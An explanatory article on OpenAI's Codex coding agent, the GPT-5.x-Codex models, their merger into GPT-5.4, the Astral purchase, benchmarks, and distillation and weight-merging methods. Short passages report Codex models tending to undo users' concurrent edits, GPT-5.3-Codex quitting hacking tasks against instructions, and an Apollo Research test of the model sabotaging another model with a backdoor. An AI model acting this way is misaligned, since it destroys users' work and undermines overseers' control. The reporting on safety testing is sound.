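# GPT-5.4, the end of OpenAI's separate Codex model, and the purchase of Astral

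## What are Codex, GPT-5.4 and Astral?

Codex is the coding agent made by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading the files of a software project, editing them, running commands and acting on the results. GPT-5.4 is a language model that OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 for all kinds of work, including programming. Astral is a company that makes free tools for programmers who use Python. OpenAI announced on 19 March 2026 that it would buy Astral.

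Both events concern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In February 2026 OpenAI's best model for programming was GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialist trained for use in that agent. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI moved that coding ability into its general model, saying that it wanted to simplify the choice between models in Codex. It called GPT-5.4 the first of its "mainline" (general) reasoning models to have the specialist's coding skills. The purchase of Astral brought OpenAI programs that a coding agent can run and the engineers who write them. GPT-5.4 is no longer current. OpenAI's strongest public model today is GPT-6.2 Astra (not a product of Astral), which came out on 17 November 2026, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

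### Codex and the models that run in it

OpenAI has used the name Codex for both a product and a family of models, which confuses people. Willison notes in his weblog post *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* that the models are not the same thing as the tools. As a rule, Codex on its own means the product, and a name with a number in it, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, means a model.

Programmers reach the product through a desktop app, a command line, an extension for their code editor or the web. All of these use the same software, the harness, which connects the model to the programmer's files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it runs. The harness first puts together a prompt containing the user's request, general instructions, a list of available tools (a shell for running commands, a web search) and a note on which folders the agent may change. It sends the prompt to the model,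 which replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to print the contents of a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop continues until the model replies with a message and no further tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* sketches an example in which a programmer asks Codex to fix a bug in a website's login code. The model requests several files, and the harness supplies their text. The model then has the harness run the project's tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, and the results show which ones fail. The model writes an edit, and the harness applies it and runs the tests again. A checking program then flags a mistake in the new lines, so the model corrects them.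 The harness runs the tests one last time, and the model writes a short message about what it changed.

The model only produces text and has no direct access to files. The harness executes commands, collects their output and enforces permissions. By default, it also keeps the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without network access. This division makes it possible to replace the model and keep the harness. According to Bolin, the command-line version of Codex works with any service that follows the same technical interface as OpenAI's. But the harness is partly tailored to specific models. It includes separate written instructions for some of them, and OpenAI's engineers adapted it for GPT-5.3-Codex. Switching models mid-conversation also makes the next step take more computation, because the system can no longer reuse results from earlier steps. A coding agent's test results therefore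 depend on both the model and the harness, even when only the model is named beside the score.

A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes. OpenAI also bills developers by the token when they use its API, the interface through which other software can call the model. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can take into account at once. GPT-5.4's standard window in Codex is 272,000 tokens. Because the harness sends the conversation so far with every step, a long job can fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a much shorter version, and continues the job. Reasoning effort is the setting, from none to xhigh ("extra high"), for how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

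### Two lines of models, September 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI launched Codex without a separate model line, releasing the command-line version in April 2025 and the web version in May. GPT-5-Codex, the first model in the GPT-5 series to carry the Codex name, followed on 15 September. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 "further optimized for agentic coding in Codex". OpenAI trained it on engineering work such as building whole projects, debugging and reviewing code.

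This training changed how much work the model did on different requests. OpenAI sorted its own employees' requests by the number of tokens the model generated. GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the shortest tenth, but took twice as long reasoning, editing and testing on the longest tenth. OpenAI therefore recommended the new model only for coding in Codex or similar tools, and described GPT-5 as the general-purpose model. From then on, it kept separate lines of coding and general-purpose models.

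| Date | Codex model | General model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | GPT-5.1 |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.1 |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |

The split was clearest in November, when OpenAI released both kinds of model in the API on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) describes the general GPT-5.1 as good at most coding tasks and the Codex versions as meant for long jobs that an agent does on its own. Developers therefore had to choose a model to suit the job.

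Six days later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a newer specialist model, became the default in Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had trained to work on a single task across several context windows, using compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. The advice to use the Codex family only for agentic coding did not change.

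OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which announced the general model, is dated December 11. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) followed a week later with the version for programmers, which was better at large changes to existing code and at working on Windows computers. The division between general and coding models was already less clear with the last model in the table. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described a coding model that also had the reasoning and professional knowledge of the general GPT-5.2.

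The two lines also differed in how people could access them. GPT-5-Codex reached the API eight days after its release in Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex went first to paying ChatGPT subscribers who used Codex, with API access to come later. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, Codex and the API on the same day.

### The tests behind the comparisons

One way to judge whether a general model can replace a specialist is to compare their scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Of the four that matter most here, two test programming, one tests operating a computer and one tests office work.

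In SWE-Bench Pro (SWE stands for software engineering), the model gets the code of a real project and a description of something to fix or add, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. It solves the task if the project's tests pass afterwards, and the score is the share of tasks solved. The public part, which OpenAI uses, has 731 tasks. An older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, all in Python. OpenAI preferred SWE-Bench Pro because it covers four programming languages and its answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

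Terminal-Bench 2.0 measures how well an AI agent works at the command line. OpenAI's examples of the tasks are compiling code, training a model and setting up a server. Automatic tests check whether the agent achieved the required result. There are 89 tasks, so each is worth more than one percentage point of the score.

The size of these test sets matters when scores are close, as they were between OpenAI's Codex and general models before GPT-5.4. At the highest reasoning effort, xhigh, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-Bench Pro and the general GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, a difference of about six tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they scored 64.0% and 62.2%, a difference of fewer than two tasks. On these two benchmarks, the specialized model of December 2025 was barely ahead of the general one. But neither benchmark measures code review or jobs that run for a whole day, both of which OpenAI had worked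 on in its Codex models. The scores also come from the xhigh setting, whereas OpenAI had recommended medium effort for most daily tasks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

OSWorld-Verified tests computer use rather than coding. The model sees screenshots of a desktop computer and has to complete everyday tasks with mouse and keyboard actions. The full set has 369 tasks. A script checks the state of the computer at the end of each one, and the score is the share of tasks the model completes. People score 72.4%, according to OpenAI.

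GDPval, which OpenAI made, takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the gross domestic product of the United States. Each task is to produce a finished piece of work, such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a staff schedule for an urgent-care clinic. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220. Experts from the occupation, rather than an automatic test, judge the model's work by comparing it with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI reports the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. A score of 50% therefore means that the model did at least as well as the professional in half of the comparisons, not that it completed half of the tasks, as it would on SWE-Bench Pro.

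### Astral and its tools

Charlie Marsh founded Astral and ran it as chief executive. Astral states its mission as making Python programmers more productive with fast tools, and in OpenAI (2026), the announcement of the purchase, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, put the number of Python developers who use them in the millions. Python itself is among the most important programming languages, particularly in AI and data science. Astral's three main tools are open source, which means that anyone can read the code and reuse it under the terms of its licence:

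- uv is a package manager, a program that finds, installs and records the libraries (ready-made code by other people) that a project needs.
- Ruff is a linter, a program that reads code without running it and flags likely mistakes; it is also a formatter, which lays code out in a uniform style.
- ty is a type checker, a program that makes sure, again without running the code, that each value is the kind of thing the code treats it as, so that nobody tries to add a number to a name.

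All three do jobs that come up in the agent's loop. In the login example, the program that flagged the new lines was a linter, and for a Python project it could well have been Ruff.

The purchase was announced on 19 March, but the two companies were to remain separate until regulators approved the deal and it closed. Only then would Astral's staff join the Codex team. By the end of the year, Astral's new owner was using its tools heavily, and *ty 1.0* (Marsh, 2026) calls ty the default type checker at OpenAI.

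### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, its last specialist coding model before GPT-5.4 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, the API and Codex |
| 19 March 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will buy Astral |
| About early May 2026 | The Astral team joins the Codex team |
| 1 December 2026 | Astral releases ty 1.0, the first version that it recommends to all users for production work |

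## What did GPT-5.3-Codex add to OpenAI's coding models?

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at working on the command line, but only slightly better at changing code in existing projects. It also began the merger of OpenAI's two lines of models, a month before GPT-5.4.

### Why OpenAI trained separate coding models

The general GPT-5 already worked in Codex. OpenAI also trained GPT-5-Codex, a version that got better results with the tools and routines of the Codex harness, Sottiaux told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2026). He called it "more at ease within the harness".

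Willison (2026) quotes a fuller explanation by Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer who works with outside developers. Chua says OpenAI trains the Codex models with the harness present, so they learn during training to use tools, work in a loop, compact the conversation and check results. OpenAI in turn designs the harness around how the model plans and recovers from errors.

For example, to change a file, the model writes a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add in a fixed format, and a tool named apply_patch makes the change. OpenAI trained its Codex models on one particular diff format. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build their own harness, strongly recommends copying OpenAI's version of the tool exactly. Other tools can work, but they take more tuning and experimentation.

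Training also affected which tools the models use and how well they use them. Latent Space's *GPT5-Codex-Max*, an interview with Brian Fioca and Bill Chen of OpenAI, mentions that Codex tends to choose the search program rg over the older grep. Developers who gave their own tools names similar to those used in training found that the model used them far more reliably.

OpenAI used the same kind of training to prevent destructive actions, such as undoing a user's work. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across changes the user had made while they were working. OpenAI addressed this during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A simulated user made conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex was working,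 and the model earned a reward if it left them alone. This training requires a setting in which the model and someone else are editing the same files.

### What the specialisation cost

A model tuned to one harness is less useful elsewhere. In the Latent Space interview, GPT-5 comes across as the more general model, which works better with unfamiliar tools and other kinds of input. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend GPT-5.3-Codex for conversation, and it had written the same about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

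It is harder to tell how much general knowledge the specialized Codex models lost. OpenAI published no score for GPT-5.2-Codex on GDPval, its test of office work, and said at the release that the model built on GPT-5.2's strengths in professional knowledge. The evidence of a loss is mostly indirect, such as OpenAI's continued advice to use the Codex models only for agentic coding.

The confusion is better documented. Kevin Ball, who interviewed Sottiaux, could choose from five models in Codex's command-line version, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.1-Codex and plain GPT-5.1, and he asked what the difference was. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, Willison recalled that GPT-5 was supposed to have made OpenAI's model names less confusing, and said that hadn't lasted.

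Sottiaux told Ball that OpenAI was aiming for one model "spectacularly good at everything", so that nobody would need to think about which model to use again. But in practice he expected several agents with different strengths to work together, with the software helping to pick among them. So OpenAI was already hoping to end the split while it was still releasing specialized models.

### A first merger of the two lines

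OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex combined the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It did not explain in the launch post how it had done this, but it did publish scores for all three models:

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing existing code) | 56.8% | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 77.3% | 64.0% | 62.2% |
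| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 81.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 64.7% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| GDPval (office work, wins or ties) | 70.9% | no score | 70.9% |

All the scores come from the xhigh reasoning effort, except GPT-5.2's on GDPval, which comes from high.

GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly better at ordinary changes to existing code than either of the December models, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2. OpenAI announced a new industry record on SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain over GPT-5.2-Codex was 0.4 percentage points, or about three of the 731 tasks. The new model also scored close to both December models on Monorepo-Bench, an internal OpenAI test in which a model has to reproduce changes to a large body of the company's own code and hidden tests check whether it succeeded.

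The gain at the command line was much larger. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 13.3 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a difference of about twelve of the 89 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex had improved on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only 5.9 points. The gain matters because coding agents do so much of their work by running commands. Some of it may come from the harness, though. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through Codex's own command-line program for this test. If it did so again in February, the new score also reflects the changes its engineers had made to the harness for GPT-5.3-Codex.

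The gain on SWE-Lancer was in between, at 5.4 points. The largest gain was 26.5 points on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer, although OpenAI later revised the new model's score. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.3-Codex needed fewer tokens than any earlier model to reach its coding results.

There is less evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex added professional knowledge. It scored exactly the same as GPT-5.2 on GDPval, using custom "skills" (ready-made instructions for particular kinds of work) like those in OpenAI's earlier tests. But without a score for GPT-5.2-Codex, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new model improved on it. OpenAI had also described GPT-5.2-Codex in much the same terms in December, as a model that built on GPT-5.2's professional knowledge and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's coding.

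Still, the tie shows that a model could have all the training for Codex and do no worse than GPT-5.2 on a broad test of office work. OpenAI would have had a good reason to keep two lines of models if specialisation had unavoidably reduced general ability, but there was no such loss on this test.

### Longer runs, steering and speed

Compaction lets Codex models work for longer than their context window would otherwise allow. Developers can trigger it through the API by sending OpenAI the conversation while it still fits in the window. OpenAI returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that carries over what the model needs to know about the earlier work. The developer's software then sends this list with its next request in place of the full history. Other agents had long summarised conversations for the same purpose, but OpenAI considers that a weaker method because its own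 is integrated with the model.

OpenAI's coding models worked alone for longer with each generation. OpenAI saw GPT-5-Codex work for more than seven hours, and later reported runs of more than 24 hours with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To demonstrate GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had it build a racing game and a diving game over millions of tokens. Along the way, the model received stock prompts such as "fix the bug" or "improve the game". The demonstration therefore shows that the model could keep improving a large project with very little direction, but not that it could finish one from a single request.

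Irregular, a security company outside OpenAI, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex on hacking challenges, allowing up to 1,000 turns for each. The model sometimes stopped before it had solved a challenge, often because it asked for hints or gave up, even though its instructions told it not to. Irregular then had to restart it from where it had left off.

Long runs also waste more work if the user notices a misunderstanding only at the end. GPT-5.3-Codex let users steer the agent while it was working, by asking questions or correcting its course, without the model losing the context. If the agent is about to rewrite the wrong part of a program, the programmer can step in before it has spent an hour on it. In the Codex app, users turned steering on in the settings.

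Users need to know what the agent is doing to steer it, and GPT-5.3-Codex changed the progress messages that show this. In earlier Codex models, the system generated these messages, and OpenAI advised developers not to ask for others in their prompts. From GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, the messages explain more about what is happening and why, and developers can shape them through the prompt.

OpenAI also advertised the model as 25% faster. It credited the gain for Codex users to its infrastructure and inference stack, the software that runs a model on OpenAI's servers. Speed can improve this way without a better model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex had become about 40% faster in the API with no change to the models, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 3 February. GitHub (2026), a widely used site for storing and sharing code, instead attributed a gain of "up to 25%" over GPT-5.2-Codex partly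 to better reasoning and execution on long tasks. Both explanations may be true, since a model that needs fewer tokens for a job also finishes sooner.

### Its part in its own development

OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". What it described was more ordinary than the phrase suggests. Its employees used Codex, including early versions of the new model, for many of the jobs that surround the training and release of a model:

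- Researchers used it to monitor the training run and find faults in it. It tracked patterns over the course of training, proposed fixes and built programs that let people compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones.
- Engineers used it to adapt the harness. It found bugs in how Codex assembled the model's context, and the reason why the system was reusing too little of its earlier computation.
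- During the launch, it helped to adjust the number of GPUs in use as traffic rose and fell.
- A data scientist built new data pipelines with it when the results of early user tests looked strange. Codex then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

In another case, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model got done per turn. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, signs of progress, and positive or negative replies from users, then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. OpenAI drew on this work when it said that the people testing the model were happier and that the agent made more progress with fewer questions. The analysis was useful, but it is weak evidence because the model being tested designed the measurement.

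All this shows that the model could take over real engineering work at an AI company, but not how much faster the research went. OpenAI wrote of a "powerful acceleration" and reported that many employees found their jobs fundamentally different from two months before, but it gave no estimate of the time saved. The closest figure came with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, when OpenAI said that engineers who used Codex had shipped roughly 70% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to code) since adopting it. Research can move at a different pace from code changes.

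Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said that some headlines overstated the model's role by claiming Codex had built itself, and pointed out that some other software firms were using AI for similar work, such as managing deployments and debugging.

OpenAI's safety tests support the more modest reading. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, has a High level for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches when it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.3-Codex based on two tests, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The second consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the code and the records of the experiments and has to explain what went wrong. This is close to the debugging that OpenAI praised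 in the launch post, yet GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex. A small drop means little with only 20 problems, but the result shows no sign of a large improvement.

A test by Apollo Research, an outside group that examines AI models for deception, found a clearer improvement in machine-learning work. Apollo told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model by retraining it, for example by planting a hidden backdoor. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human practitioners. But the tasks were short, the goal was explicit and the model did not have to hide its actions from realistic monitoring. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was good at well-defined pieces of AI research that people assigned to it, but neither the launch post nor the tests showed that it could run the research itself.

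### Where people could use it

At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex was available in every version of Codex to people with a paid ChatGPT plan. It was not yet available through the API, which other companies would normally use to build it into their own products. OpenAI said it was working to enable API access safely. On launch day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

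Some programmers could use the model outside Codex before OpenAI opened it to all API customers. On 9 February, for example, GitHub began offering it in its coding assistant, Copilot, to subscribers on the Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise plans. They could select it in the code editor Visual Studio Code, on their phones, on the command line and in Copilot's coding agent.

OpenAI opened general API access to GPT-5.3-Codex on 24 February, 19 days after the model's launch, compared with 27 days for GPT-5.2-Codex. It released GPT-5.4 nine days after API access opened.

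## How did its coding abilities get into GPT-5.4?

OpenAI has not explained how it gave GPT-5.4 the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, but it has confirmed that its coding and general reasoning models are now one line. Other AI companies have documented three ways to put a specialist model's skills into a general model, and any of them, or a mixture, would be consistent with what OpenAI has published.

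### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, says the model "incorporates" the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI chose the number 5.4 to mark this change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares the model mainly with GPT-5.2 because there was never a GPT-5.3 Thinking ("Thinking" is the label for the reasoning models in ChatGPT). OpenAI kept ChatGPT's Instant models out of the merger and expected them to develop at a different speed from the Thinking models.

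The system card describes GPT-5.4's training only in general terms. It lists broad sources of data, such as the public internet and material from partners, and explains that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to think before they answer through reinforcement learning. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, noted in *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* that the explanation of training methods had not changed.

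Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports training "our agents" to undo their own changes after a long job while leaving a simulated user's work alone. GPT-5.4 did this much better than earlier models. The training resembles what GPT-5.3-Codex received against destructive actions, which suggests that OpenAI used some coding-agent training in making GPT-5.4. The passage doesn't specify at what stage, or whether a specialist model received the training first.

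On GPT-5.4's release day, Willison wondered whether a GPT-5.4-Codex would follow or whether OpenAI had merged the Codex line into the main one. In April, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed that there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex. He wrote that since GPT-5.4 the company had "unified Codex and the main model into a single system" and no longer had a separate coding line (quoted in Willison, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the last standalone Codex model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*.

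The launch post, the system card and Huet's statement don't say whether GPT-5.4 started from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex or a new model. They also don't say whether any of the training data came from GPT-5.3-Codex, or how much of the training was programming.

### Two meanings of "merging"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "merging", which can describe a decision about products or an operation on neural networks.

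OpenAI merged two product lines, which a company can do without combining any existing models. It could train its next general model on more programming and stop making the specialist model.

Researchers also use "merging" to mean combining the weights of two models. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a language model turns input into output. If two models have the same structure, a researcher can average their weights, number by number, to get a third model. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4. Huet's phrase "a single system" fits this method and the others equally well.

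All three methods belong to post-training, the work a company does after a model has learned to predict text from trillions of tokens. In joint training, the company trains one model on everything from the start. In distillation, it first trains specialist models and then uses them to train another model. In weight merging, it trains specialist models and combines their weights arithmetically.

### Training one model on everything

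Joint training uses reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. A programming task can be like those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the model works on it as it would in Codex. A program then runs the project's tests and gives a reward, for instance 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, so nobody has to show the model a correct solution.

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes how it did this in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It trained the model in about 120,000 coding environments, many built from problems that programmers had reported on GitHub. The model had only a shell, a tool for replacing text and a command to finish, and had to discover by itself how to work well. Its scores also rose in mathematics and general reasoning, so training on code need not weaken other skills.

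A common way to turn such rewards into learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $G$ is the number of attempts. If one attempt in four passes the tests, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely.

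To train a general model, the company mixes these tasks with others and gives each kind a suitable reward. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes taking this approach in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It combined reasoning, agent work and training on human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning. Fixed rules checked the results of reasoning and agent tasks, while a second model graded open-ended answers against written criteria.

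DeepSeek found that the single stage balanced the different skills and avoided catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Forgetting is a particular danger when a company trains skills one after another. DeepSeek reported that the finished model performed about as well as GPT-5. But the model had already learned from specialist models before this stage, so it is not a pure case of joint training.

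Mixing tasks can also cause progress on one skill to set another back, which Xiaomi calls the "see-saw" effect. The Chinese delivery company Meituan describes the same problem in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025). Answers in mathematics, programming and agent work differed a lot in length and other characteristics, so the training data shifted from one batch to the next. The mixed training gave poorer results, and Meituan switched to separate specialists.

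That may not be a general limit. Meituan saw the problem in a set-up where older copies of the model being trained generate its practice attempts. Four months later, Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) credited a multi-domain reinforcement learning framework with helping the model learn agent skills stably. DeepSeek, by contrast, replaced the mixed stage entirely with a form of distillation in its next major model.

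### Learning from specialist models

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to match another, the teacher. The simplest version copies the teacher's outputs. A coding specialist solves a large number of tasks, the company selects good solutions, and the student learns to predict them token by token. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is:

$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T} \sum_t \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

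Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is a solution generated by the teacher $\pi_T$, and $\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the student's probability for the solution's next token, given the task and the earlier tokens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many solutions. The loss falls as the student's probabilities for the teacher's tokens rise.

To prepare V3.2 for its joint stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six areas, including programming and agentic coding, all from the same base model. Each specialist then produced training data for the general model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that models trained on this data performed only marginally below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

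A student that learns by copying sees only the situations its teacher got into, which is a weakness in long coding jobs. If a good teacher rarely breaks the project it is working on, its solutions contain few examples of repairing the damage. A student that does break the project has had little practice at recovering, and its next steps may make things worse.

On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student make the attempt. The teacher does not write a solution. It processes the student's text and calculates how probable it would have considered each token. The loss becomes:

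$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S} \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Now $y$ comes from the student, and the loss (the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose the student starts to edit a file before running the tests, and it gave the first token of that edit a probability of 0.5. If the coding teacher gives the same token 0.9, the training signal is log(0.9/0.5), or about +0.59, and the token becomes more likely. With a teacher probability of 0.05, the signal is about −2.3 and the token becomes less likely.

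*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, because this signal replaces the advantage. But the practical difference is large, because a test produces one score for an attempt that may run to many thousands of tokens, whereas the teacher scores every token.

Xiaomi used this method with several teachers. It first trained specialists for coding, search, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, then had the student make attempts in each area under the guidance of the matching teacher. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares the student's scores with those of the best teacher on each test, including these:

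| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (changing real projects) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

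Coding ability transferred well. On SWE-bench Verified, the student gained 5.6 of the 6.4 points that separated it from the teacher, leaving a gap of about four of the 500 tasks. On LiveCodeBench, it scored slightly higher than the teacher. But it closed less than a third of its gap with the web-search teacher, and its creative writing got worse, so Xiaomi's claim that the method keeps the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains" is too strong. By default, Xiaomi also added ordinary rewards for correct results to the teachers' signal, so distillation may not account for all of the gains.

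*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) used on-policy distillation on a larger scale, with more than ten teachers. Its loss adds up the student's distance from each teacher, weighted by that teacher's importance. DeepSeek also compared the probabilities of every possible next token, not just the one the student had chosen, which takes more computation and memory but made training steadier. It preferred this method to weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning, which it says often reduce performance. Companies were still using the method in November, when *Micius-Flash* (2026) described a model for engineering work that combined four specialists this way.

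With several teachers, the company has to decide which one should judge an attempt and what to do when they disagree, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. A coding teacher may favour a terse reply where a writing teacher would favour a full one. The student can also get worse at things it already did well. For a later model, MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi therefore included a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, to preserve its performance on tasks where the other teachers would make it worse.

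### Combining the weights

Weight merging needs no further training, at least for the merge itself. It works with specialists that have the same structure and, in practice, the same starting model. For each specialist, the researcher subtracts the starting weights from the finished ones. The result is a task vector, a list of the changes that the specialist's training made. The researcher then adds these changes back to the starting model:

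$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0 \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The starting weights are $\theta_0$, the weights of specialist $i$ are $\theta_i$, and the number $\lambda_i$ sets how much of that specialist's change to use. Take an imaginary network with only three weights:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
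| Coding specialist | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Office-work specialist | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Coding task vector | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Office-work task vector | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Merged model, both λ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Merged model, both λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

With both factors at 0.5, the result is the plain average of the two specialists, and each keeps only half of its change to the first two weights. With both at 1, the first two weights keep the full changes. Interference occurs at the third weight, which the specialists moved in opposite directions. Their changes cancel out, so both lose whatever that weight contributed to their skill.

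The Canadian company Cohere made merging central to its 111-billion-weight model Command A. The paper *Command A* (2025) describes six specialist models, for code, mathematics, safety, languages, long texts and answering from retrieved documents. Cohere trained all six from one instruction-following model and averaged their weights. It then trained six new specialists from the merged model, using reinforcement learning and related methods, and averaged again. Finally, it "polished" the model to repair faults from the merge and improve its style. Cohere also tried task vectors, but they brought no significant gain over a weighted average.

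The finished model was competitive with larger companies' models of the time. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, it scored 86.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.5%. On Bird-SQL, which tests database queries, it scored 59.5% and GPT-4o scored 50.5%. A merged model can therefore be good at code, but these scores don't measure how much of the code specialist's ability the merge preserved, because they compare the final model with its competitors, not with the specialist.

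Cohere reported that some specialists made others worse when it merged them, which it called "collisions". Even small differences in how they formatted similar answers could cause one. To find which specialists were responsible, Cohere left them out one at a time. It also gave every specialist some training data from the other fields to keep them compatible. Specialists also forgot some of what they could do before, especially with long texts, because most of them trained on short ones. Merging a specialist with its starting model, by averaging the two, brought back much of what it had lost.

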